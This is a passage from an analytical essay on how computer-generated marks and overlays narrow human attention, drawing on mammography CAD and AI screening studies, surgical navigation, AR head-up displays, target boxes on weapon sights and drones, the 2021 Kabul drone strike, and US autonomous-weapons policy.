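The figures for the eight-mass search need correcting because people answered only "present" or "absent" before classifying the mass, and never pointed to it. If they mistook something inside a misplaced box for a mass, they got credit for finding the cancer outside it. This must have happened often, since people with CAD reported a mass on 47% of the healthy images with a box and 32% of those without one, compared with 13% of healthy images in the group without CAD.

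A rough correction is possible. Suppose that people who fail to see the cancer still answer "present" as often as they do on similar healthy images. If m is the share of cancers they fail to see and f is the false alarm rate, then

recorded miss rate = m(1 − f)

which gives m = 23% without CAD, 24% with CAD but no box, and 46% with a box elsewhere. So a misplaced box probably did much more harm in this search than the table shows, while a missing box did little. People may have accepted something in the box as the mass and stopped looking. Kunar and colleagues did not make this correction, and it is only as good as the assumption about guessing.

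When people did report a mass, a misplaced box also affected how they classified it. Across the rare and common conditions, they correctly classified 60% of cancers outside the box and 72% of those inside it. Kunar and colleagues suggest that people assumed anything outside the box was benign. The soldiers in Reiner's study likewise treated marks as evidence about whether a figure was hostile.

The reliability of the marks matters here too. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (*Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, 2024) compared a red circle that usually marked the target with one that was often wrong. When the usually reliable circle marked something else, people missed more targets, and they gave up sooner when there was no target. The unreliable circle had neither effect. This fits Yeh and Wickens's finding that a less reliable cue caused less tunneling, and stopping early would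 explain both results.

### Radiologists with current software

Training might protect radiologists from these errors, but the older evidence is mixed and limited. Kunar and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Zheng and others which suggested that radiologists found fewer cancers in unmarked areas, but only a few radiologists took part. They also cite a large British trial in which one reader with CAD found about as many cancers as two readers without it.

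Recent studies of AI are more favorable. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists who read 150 mammograms with and without AI (*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*). With AI, the radiologists found more lesions in no extra time (Iversen, 2025, *AI system found to boost mammo lesion detection without increasing reading time*) and concentrated more on the lesions and less on the breast as a whole (AuntMinnie, *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*).

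This is the same narrowing of search that Drew and colleagues saw in the laboratory, but here performance improved. A radiologist who spends less time on healthy tissue and more on a tumor is using that time well, provided the software has marked the tumor. Gommers and colleagues warn that directing the eyes with marks could increase automation bias.

Half of the 150 cases contained a cancer, which limits what the experiment can show about screening. In Kunar's search for one known cancer, people with CAD missed about 2% of unmarked cancers when half of the images contained a cancer, and 15% to 26% when cancers were rare. Radiologists who expect a cancer in every second case may search unmarked tissue much more carefully than they do in routine screening.

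Sweden's MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, tested AI in routine breast cancer screening, where cancer occurs at its natural rate. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. Results published in 2026 also covered interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings and which include some that radiologists missed. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could easily be chance, but a large increase in missed cancers should have raised the rate with AI.

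This is good evidence that AI did not make screening worse overall. It is weaker evidence about the marks, because the software also sorted the mammograms by risk. Most mammograms had one reader instead of the usual two, and radiologists saw marks only on the riskier ones. Marks could also cause some missed cancers even if total detection rose. If they helped radiologists find ten more cancers but led them to overlook two unmarked ones, the trial would record eight extra cancers, and nobody could tell which two women the marks had harmed.

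### Looking before the marks appear

If marks make people stop searching early, one remedy is to show the marks only after an unaided search. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared this arrangement with marks shown with the image. People missed fewer cancers overall when the marks came second, and did not make more false alarms. In another experiment, people could call up the marks themselves but rarely did. A fixed order therefore looks more promising than letting people choose when to see the marks.

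The usual explanation is that radiologists can follow their habits when they search unaided. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a study of chest X-rays, argues that showing marks from the start may change how radiologists locate and check abnormalities, whereas marks shown afterwards do not affect the first systematic search.

Some of the benefit may also come from looking twice. To separate this from the effect of the marks, an experimenter has to compare a second look with marks to a second look without them. *Errors in visual search* describes experiments with this design. They also show that early stopping depends on who is searching, since online participants missed more targets and gave up sooner on empty displays than laboratory participants. Professionals also hurry, but the effect may be smaller in them than in hurried volunteers.

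A look-first rule could also make the first search less careful, because readers who know that marks are coming may expect the software to catch what they miss. A hospital could guard against this by recording the reader's answer before the marks appear and checking how many cancers readers find unaided. A fall in that number over the months would suggest that readers are searching less carefully.

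Even under this rule, the marks might also lead a reader to dismiss a cancer they have already reported. The protection is strongest if readers can add findings after seeing the marks but need a reason to withdraw one. Radiologists have not settled when to show AI information. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Gommers's group has been running further studies of whether to show it immediately or on request.

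### Outlines over a surgeon's view

A surgeon who navigates by an overlay needs it throughout the procedure, so a rule about looking without it first offers little protection. In *Surgeons Blinded by Enhanced Navigation* (2013), Dixon, Daly and colleagues had 32 surgeons and trainees guide an endoscope, a thin instrument with a camera, to a target point in a cadaver. Fifteen saw outlines of the anatomy drawn over the video, and 17 saw the ordinary video. A serious complication and a screw, both unexpected, were in view near the target point.

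| | With the overlay | Ordinary video |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the complication | 0 of 15 | 7 of 17 |
| Noticed the screw | 1 of 15 | 7 of 17 |
| Noticed at least one of them | 1 of 15 | 12 of 17 |

The overlay made people more accurate, with a median distance from the target point of 2.1 millimeters, compared with 4.1 for those without it. The differences in the table are unlikely to be due to chance (p = .008 for the complication and p = .041 for the screw). Since Dixon and colleagues assigned people to the displays at random, the overlay very probably caused the extra misses. That makes this some of the strongest evidence that an overlay can do harm, although each person had only one chance to notice the complication and one to notice the screw.

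It is less clear why the overlay made people miss the screw. The outlines may have held their attention or made the tissue behind the lines harder to see. The overlay may also have removed the need to look around. People with the ordinary video had to study the anatomy to work out where they were, and might have come across the screw while doing so.

The misses count as inattentional blindness because nobody had told the surgeons to expect either object. Missing the complication also fits Wickens's definition of tunneling, because surgeons know that a complication can matter more than reaching the target point. Five of the 17 people without the overlay noticed neither object, so removing the overlay would not have prevented every miss.

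### Reading text on a windscreen

Drivers have less time than surgeons to recover after missing something. In *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDs*, de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard (2025) had 24 people drive a real car around a closed test track in Virginia. They followed about 150 meters behind another car at 35 miles per hour and, on most trials, read text messages aloud from a HUD. The experimenters asked them to call out when they saw the other car's upper brake light, a child-sized mannequin at the roadside, or a small gray target there. The brake light came on for two seconds.

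The totals in the paper give these results for each length of text.

| Text on the windscreen | Missed or reported late |
|---|---|
| None | 5 of 144 (3%) |
| One line | 14 of 144 (10%) |
| Two lines | 19 of 144 (13%) |
| Three lines | 22 of 144 (15%) |

Drivers never missed the mannequin entirely, but they missed 32 of the 192 brake lights. Eye tracking suggested they were looking at the light in 29 of these cases. They also missed the small target four times while apparently looking at it, for a total of 33 cases of inattentional blindness by the paper's definition. The drivers knew what to look for, so surprise doesn't explain the misses.

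The phrase "looking at the light" is doubtful, however, because the text lay over the part of the scene where the light appeared, and the eye tracker could not show whether drivers were focusing on the text, about three meters away, or on the car far beyond it. Many of them may have been reading the text. This makes the result less surprising, but it supports the central worry about overlays, that people can direct their eyes at the road without paying attention to it.

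The experiment shows that reading while driving made drivers miss brake lights, but not that putting the text on the windscreen increased the misses, because nobody read the same messages on a dashboard. Drivers reading from a dashboard would have had to look away from the road and might have missed more. NASA's early runway experiments did include a head-down display.

The text was also unrelated to driving, so we can infer little from the findings about an overlay that marks hazards. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard cite two studies in which boxes around hazards, such as pedestrians or a braking car, made drivers less likely to overlook them.

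### Walking among real and virtual objects

Virtual objects did not always draw more attention than real ones when people were walking. Kim, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *On the Go with AR*, had 24 people walk through an indoor area wearing a HoloLens 2 and look for 12 glowing "gems." Six were real lamps, and six were virtual copies that the experimenters matched to them as closely as they could. On half of the walks, the headset added many virtual decorations. On half, people also had to stay inside a green ring that moved along the route at 0.92 meters per second.

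People found more of the real gems than the virtual ones, which is the opposite of what would happen if virtual objects always drew attention away from the world. The most likely reason is that the headset could show virtual objects only in a limited part of the view, while people could see real ones outside it. The extra decorations made people turn their heads more but did not reliably change how many gems they found.

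Earlier experiments, in which all the targets were virtual, had found that people remembered virtual objects better than real ones. When people had to look for both kinds, they recalled the two about equally well, so the earlier results may be due more to what people were asked to find than to a general effect of headsets.

Kim and colleagues also put a virtual model of Godzilla, 1.9 meters tall, in a side passage. Sixteen of the 24 people noticed it during their eight walks. Fifteen of them first noticed it on a walk without the ring and one on a walk with it. The paper's test statistic for this difference is too large to be possible with 24 people, but the conclusion holds, since chance would produce a split that uneven about once in 2,000 times. People were also more likely to first notice the model on walks with fewer decorations.

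The ring gave people a second task and set their pace, and they turned their heads less while following it. Those who noticed the Godzilla model had turned their heads more than those who missed it. Some of those who missed it may therefore never have had it in the headset's field of view, so they could not have seen it however they divided their attention. Asking people to keep up with someone walking at the same pace on the pavement might have had the same effect as the ring.

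The experiment can't show that wearing the headset made people overlook real things, because everyone wore one on every walk and Godzilla was part of the overlay. A direct test would put a real obstacle in the passage and compare people following the ring with people following a painted line at the same speed.

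## Target boxes on weapon system video

Armed forces already use software that draws boxes around possible targets in the view people use to decide whether to fire. No published experiment appears to have measured how often people using such a display overlook an unmarked civilian with the boxes and without them. Any judgment about tunneling on these displays therefore depends on how closely they resemble the displays researchers have tested. Rifle sights, small attack drones and intelligence analysts' screens resemble the tested displays in different ways.

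### What the operator sees

SMASH, from the Israeli company Smart Shooter, is a fire-control sight that fits on a rifle. Wasserbly (2023) reported for the defense publisher Janes that the software finds a target in the sight's field of view and displays a box around it. The shooter selects the target and locks on, and the weapon then fires only when the sight is aligned to hit, allowing for the target's movement. The US Army is issuing more of these sights to use against small drones (Army Recognition, *U.S. Army expands SMASH 2000LE fire control systems*). SMASH sights also work against ground targets (Autonomy Global, *AI-Powered SMASH 3000 Fire Control System Selected for Australian Army Counter-Drone Evaluation*).

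The shooter chooses the target, and SMASH controls when the shot is fired. The sight does not mark a person standing behind the target. Wasserbly calls SMASH a reflex sight, which reflects its marks onto glass that the shooter looks through, so it resembles a head-up display more than a video screen.

A promotional article in Army Technology credits the sight with reducing collateral damage because it releases the shot only when a hit is assured. That is plausible for stray bullets, since fewer misses put bystanders at less risk. But the sight checks only whether the bullet will hit the boxed object, not whether the shooter has boxed the wrong person or overlooked someone in the line of fire.

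With small attack drones that track a target, the operator flies using video from the drone's camera and selects an object, such as a truck. Software then keeps the box on the truck and steers the drone into it. Armies value this because the drone can continue when jamming cuts the radio link, which often happens near the target. The operator's main decision therefore comes when the drone locks on. After that, the operator can at most call off the attack, and only if the link still works.

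At that moment, the operator may be unable to see who is near the truck. Suppose the camera has a 90-degree field of view, the picture is 1,280 pixels wide and the drone flies at 20 meters per second. At a distance of D meters, the picture covers a width of 2D meters, so someone 1.7 meters tall, seen from the side, is 1.7 × 1,280/(2D) = 1,088/D pixels high.

| Distance to the truck | Time to impact | Width of the scene | Height of a standing person |
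|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 15 s | 600 m | 4 pixels |
| 100 m | 5 s | 200 m | 11 pixels |
| 20 m | 1 s | 40 m | 54 pixels |

An operator who locks on at 300 meters has little chance of recognizing a figure four pixels high as a child. By the time the picture is clear enough, about a second remains. A better camera would change these numbers, but the picture would still get clearer as time ran out. Missing the child at 300 meters would not be attentional tunneling, because dividing attention differently would not have helped the operator recognize the child.

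Intelligence software draws boxes around many more objects and usually gives its users more time. Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the US military, grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017 to have software detect objects in drone video. Software of this kind draws boxes around the types of objects that its developers trained it to recognize. It draws none around other types of objects, people who are indoors, or people it fails to detect. An analyst decides which of the boxed objects deserve a closer look and whether to pass one on as a possible target.

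Someone else may approve the strike later, perhaps after seeing only a short clip centered on the boxed object. Approval is a weak safeguard against tunneling if the approver sees only what the analyst was already looking at. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

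### Which differences matter

Video puts the box and the scene on the same surface, but in NASA's experiments symbols and scene competed for attention even then. The box does have the advantage of being conformal, meaning it moves with its object. In McCann's timing experiments, people switched from the runway to the symbols almost without delay once the runway stopped moving behind them. A box that stays on a truck should likewise seem to belong to the truck, and so be easy to take in together with it.

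That helps with the truck, but not much with a child walking beside it. The child moves differently from both the truck and the box, and the box makes the truck stand out more than the child. The 1998 evidence that conformal symbols keep people from missing an unmarked object was also weak. This difference from a HUD probably weakens tunneling only slightly, if at all.

The narrow view should weaken tunneling but cause more misses overall. An unmarked person in the picture is never far from the box, so someone looking at the box is already looking near the person. The cue may have helped Warden's participants find the explosive device in this way. But a camera zoomed in on a truck can't show the school bus behind it, and Graybeal's soldiers faced the same problem when they zoomed in on a marked figure. An experiment that places every unmarked person within the picture would measure only the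 effect on tunneling.

Camera movement probably makes the problem worse. When a camera follows a car, the car stays near the middle of the screen while the street slides past, which makes a pedestrian's own movement harder to distinguish from the background's. A drone crew may also follow one vehicle for hours, whereas most searches in the experiments lasted seconds, so the experiments can't show what happens to attention after hours of watching the same box.

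Whether the search can continue after the first find also matters. An analyst who marks a truck and continues through the video is like Warden's participants, who could keep looking and showed no significant tunneling. A soldier who fires at the first box is more like the 1998 participants, whose trials ended with the first report, because the shot ends the search before anyone can correct a mistake.

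Aiming may add to the problem. The Dutch pilots in Van der Burg's simulator flew worse when they had to keep a target inside a small circle than when they did not have to aim. A shooter who keeps a sight on a boxed drone while waiting for the weapon to fire does a similar task. But a sight that calculates where to aim may spare the shooter some of the precision that took up the pilots' attention. Researchers could test which effect is larger by placing something important in the background and comparing how often shooters notice it with the lock on and off.

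Operators may also misunderstand what a missing box means. Warden's participants knew that the machine never cued explosive devices, but when software boxes both vehicles and people, users have some reason to think that a courtyard with no boxes is empty.

Other differences favor the operators. They are trained and know that a mistake may kill someone, whereas Warden's participants lost nothing by missing a picture of a bomb. Colleagues may be watching the same feed. Real software also makes mistakes, which can encourage people to look around more. None of this guarantees protection. The surgeons who navigated with an overlay were also trained, and all 15 missed the complication.

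The risk of tunneling is probably lowest for an analyst with time to review recorded video and highest for a soldier or drone operator with a few seconds to act. For the soldier and the drone operator, however, poor visibility and stopping the search after firing may cause more missed targets than tunneling does.

### The child in the Kabul video

People can miss a civilian on weapon video even when there is no target box to distract them. On August 29, 2021, three days after an Islamic State attack at Kabul's airport killed 13 American troops, US forces fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in the city and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. According to Janes, a strike cell in Qatar had wrongly identified Zamarai Ahmadi, an aid worker, as a threat and followed his car around Kabul.

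Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, then reviewed the strike. His review drew on sworn interviews with 29 people, 22 of them directly involved, according to his office's fact sheet, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). The full report is classified, so the public evidence is mainly the fact sheet and what the general told reporters.

The investigators could see a child at the compound in the video from two minutes before the launch, but the strike cell had not noticed the child. In Stars and Stripes (2021), the general calls the child "100% not obvious" and says a viewer would have had to be looking for one. According to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, he then told The New York Times that six people, two of them children, were in view with nine seconds to go. He thought viewers could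 easily have missed those children too.

In these public accounts, the general attributed the strike to execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, and did not blame a software mark. The strike cell expected a car full of explosives and was watching the Corolla. Expectations alone can direct attention much as a cue does, and a box on the car would have given the crew another reason to look there.

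Wickens's definition of tunneling includes keeping to a single explanation for too long, so it covers more than the missed child. The strike cell interpreted the Corolla's movements as those of an attacker. The general told reporters that the same intelligence could have had an innocent interpretation. If the crew had seen the child, they might have held fire, but they might still have believed that the car carried a bomb. Software that correctly boxed a white Corolla would not have corrected that belief, because the mistake was about who was driving and what was inside.

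The evidence about the child is also limited, because the investigators already knew that children had died and therefore knew what to look for. In Dawn's *US watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike that killed 10*, the general acknowledges that the evidence is there when someone looks for it "after the fact". In a fairer test, researchers would mix the Kabul video with similar videos of empty courtyards and show them all to analysts without telling them which was which. The researchers would also have to count false reports, since people looking hard for a child in an unclear picture will sometimes see one who isn't there.

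Steven Kwon, who led the organization that employed Ahmadi, asked how there could be a mistake when no one had acted wrongly. The experiments partly answer his question by showing that careful people can miss something visible when they are concentrating on something else and don't expect it. But commanders can foresee this and plan for it, so an operator's honest mistake may still reflect a poor procedure.

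A careful search under that procedure can also be out of date by the time a crew fires, whether or not the display has boxes. Going by the times in the review, someone who checked the compound two minutes before launch might have found one child, with difficulty. In the last nine seconds there were six people to find.

### What the miss rates would mean in 1,000 scenes

Suppose an operator looks at 1,000 scenes, each with a possible military target, and 20 of them also contain a protected person the software does not mark. The table applies the miss rates from two earlier experiments to those 20 people.

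| Experiment supplying the miss rates | Missed with no box in the scene | Missed with a box on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues, 1998 | 5.6 | 9.4 |
| Warden, 2024, monitor only | 8.7 | 9.5 |

The 1998 rates imply 3.8 more missed people with the box than without it. Warden's three experiments together give a best estimate of 0.8 more, with a 95% interval from 0.2 fewer to 2 more. These figures are only illustrative, because the participants were looking for pictures of weapons rather than for civilians, and nobody fired at anything.

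The two experiments give very similar estimates of how many people an operator would miss with the box, but different estimates of how many the operator would miss without it. The similarity is partly luck, because the tasks differed and Warden's participants missed more devices on the HoloLens than on the monitor. But removing the box would prevent less than half of the misses at the 1998 rates, and less than a tenth at Warden's monitor rates.

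Removing the box would also lead to more errors on routine targets. On Warden's monitor, people made these errors in 13% of searches without a cue and 5% with one, even though some of the cues were wrong. Some of the extra errors would be harmless, such as failing to find a truck, but others could lead someone to fire at the wrong object.

With 0.8 more missed people, the box would reduce harm overall if more than one in 100 of the errors it prevented would have harmed a protected person. With 3.8 more, the proportion would have to exceed one in 21. Both thresholds assume that every missed person is harmed, which biases the comparison against the box. Nobody has measured the actual proportion, which probably depends on the target and its surroundings, such as a tank in a desert or a man in a market.

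A direct test could replace these borrowed rates, but the number of scenes it needed would depend on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misses from 28% to 47%, researchers would need about 100 scenes with an unmarked person in each condition. To detect a rise from 43.5% to 47.5%, they would need about 2,400 in each. These figures treat every scene as an independent observation. Showing the same people both kinds of display could reduce the number of scenes needed, but that number would rise again if the box affected some people more than others.

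A realistic test needs many more scenes because unmarked civilians must be rare. If only 2% of scenes contain one, showing 2,400 such scenes in each condition requires 120,000 scenes per condition, or more than 330 hours of viewing at ten seconds each. Including civilians more often would save time, but participants would then expect them and look harder. A practical compromise would be to record many misses in a test where civilians are frequent, then run a smaller test where they are rare to see how much the overall miss rate rises.

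### Boxing civilians, hiding boxes and adding observers

An obvious remedy is for the software to box protected people and objects as well as targets. It could work even if operators came to rely on it completely. Suppose that it boxes a share r of the 20 protected people and that operators miss 5% of those it boxes. Suppose also, as the worst case, that they miss everyone it leaves unboxed. The number of people they miss is then

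20 × (1 − 0.95r)

which is below 9.4 if r is more than 56%, and below 5.6 if r is more than 76%. Software that boxed 80% of the protected people would leave 4.8 unnoticed in this worst case.

False marks are a serious problem for this remedy. If the software also put a "protected" box in 10% of the 980 scenes with no protected person, it would mark those 98 scenes wrongly and 16 of the other 20 correctly. Only about one warning in seven would be real, and operators might start to ignore them. Monfort's participants overlooked more tanks when the software also marked houses. Gardony's program marked civilians as well as the figure that mattered, and the marks were then almost useless to the soldiers.

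The two kinds of box would have to look different, so that nobody mistook a warning for a target. Even then, someone might fire at a civilian whom the software had wrongly labeled a fighter. The software also can't box people the camera can't see. An operator who sees no warning over a house has learned little about who is inside, and the display should make that clear.

Even software that cannot recognize civilians could hide its boxes for a final look before firing, and keep tracking the target while the operator searches the unmarked video. The closest evidence is encouraging but indirect. Dehais and colleagues helped people detect alarms by briefly removing the information they were concentrating on, although this interrupted their main task. Kunar found that people missed fewer cancers when they looked before the marks appeared. In a final look, however, the operator has already seen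 the box and will remember where it was.

The operator should have a specific task during the final look, such as reporting how many people are in the picture, because an instruction just to check again might produce another look at the truck. Softer boxes are less promising, since the soldiers in Gardony's study gained nothing from a soft highlight.

The time this takes may be acceptable. A ten-second look at each of 1,000 scenes takes about 2.8 hours. If it revealed half of the 9.4 people the operator would otherwise miss at the 1998 rates, it would find one person for every 35 minutes of looking. That is little time to spend before a planned strike. But a soldier with a drone diving toward them can't spend ten seconds looking, and the operator of an attack drone may have to look before locking on, when people are hardest to see.

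A second observer could help more, but only if the two observers tend to miss different people. If each misses 47% of the 20 people and their misses are independent, both will miss the same 22%, or 4.4 people on average. If the second observer instead watches a feed without boxes and misses 28%, the average falls to 2.6.

It is optimistic to assume that observers miss people independently. Suppose instead that eight of the 20 people are so hard to see that every observer misses them. An observer who misses 9.4 people in total then misses about 12% of the other 12. A second observer will find most of those, but the pair will still miss 8.2 people. In that case, adding an observer helps much less than getting a clearer picture or watching from another angle.

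Observers can also share a false belief. A colleague who has heard that the Corolla carries a bomb will watch that car. Said's review recommended procedures to reduce confirmation bias, wider information sharing within the strike cell and with supporting units, and a review of how strike cells assess whether civilians are present. He wanted people to ask what else they might be seeing. Sharing information can help them do that, but can also spread the first crew's interpretation.

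One way to avoid this would be to have an observer watch the whole video image and look only for people, without being told which vehicle is under suspicion. The observer would also need a direct way to stop the strike. Six people were visible nine seconds before launch, so a warning relayed through several others might have arrived too late.

### What US policy requires of the display

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main American policy on weapons that can act partly by themselves. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also requires displays and controls that trained operators can readily understand, for example because they clearly indicate what the person has to do and what the system will do. The displays and controls must also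 provide transparent feedback on the system's status and include clear procedures for turning functions on and off.

These three rules are about understanding the machine. A display could satisfy them all by showing the operator that the tracker is working, which object it is following and how to switch it off, and still draw attention away from a child beside the target. The directive does not require that operators be able to notice people the software has not marked.

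Another provision requires technology that the relevant personnel can understand, audit and explain. Paul Scharre, of the think tank Center for a New American Security, noted that the requirement was new in the 2023 version and connected it with the difficulty of explaining deep learning systems (Scharre, 2023). An explanation of why software boxed a truck may help an operator reject a wrong box, but it would reveal a missed civilian only if it prompted the operator to look elsewhere.

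The Pentagon's classification of a system determines which other rules apply. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. In a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator selects the targets, but software may find and track them, cue them to the operator, time the shot or guide the weapon in the last stretch of flight. Under these definitions, a SMASH sight and a drone that follows a truck its operator has chosen are probably both semi-autonomous. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

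The classification matters because many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, while purely semi-autonomous ones do not. The first review includes a check that the design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets". So the directive's most relevant safeguard for civilians does not apply to weapons whose operator chooses from boxed targets. For those weapons, the directive relies on the operator's judgment, which tunneling would impair.

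The directive may not cover intelligence software at all, because it excludes systems that are not weapon systems. An analyst's screen could then influence which targets a commander considers without having to meet even the three display requirements. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses treating a kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as itself a weapon system. That approach could bring the analyst's screen under the directive.

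Semi-autonomous weapons must still pass rigorous testing in realistic conditions, and the directive's definitions give testers a reason to look for tunneling. The directive lists human error and faulty human-machine interaction among the causes of failure. It also counts unacceptable levels of collateral damage as unintended engagements, and the tests are meant to keep the probability of such engagements acceptably low. A test director could therefore measure how often operators miss unmarked civilians with the boxes on and off. But the directive does not require that comparison, and testing only whether operators hit the boxed target would not reveal the problem.

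The 2023 wording may no longer be current. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official says the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for the use of force. Operators can fairly be held responsible only if the display lets them see whom they might harm.

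A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the defense secretary how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a revision that sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgment. Compressed testing may matter most for target boxes. A short trial with 100 unmarked civilians in each condition could detect an effect as large as the one in 1998 but would usually miss a rise of four percentage points.
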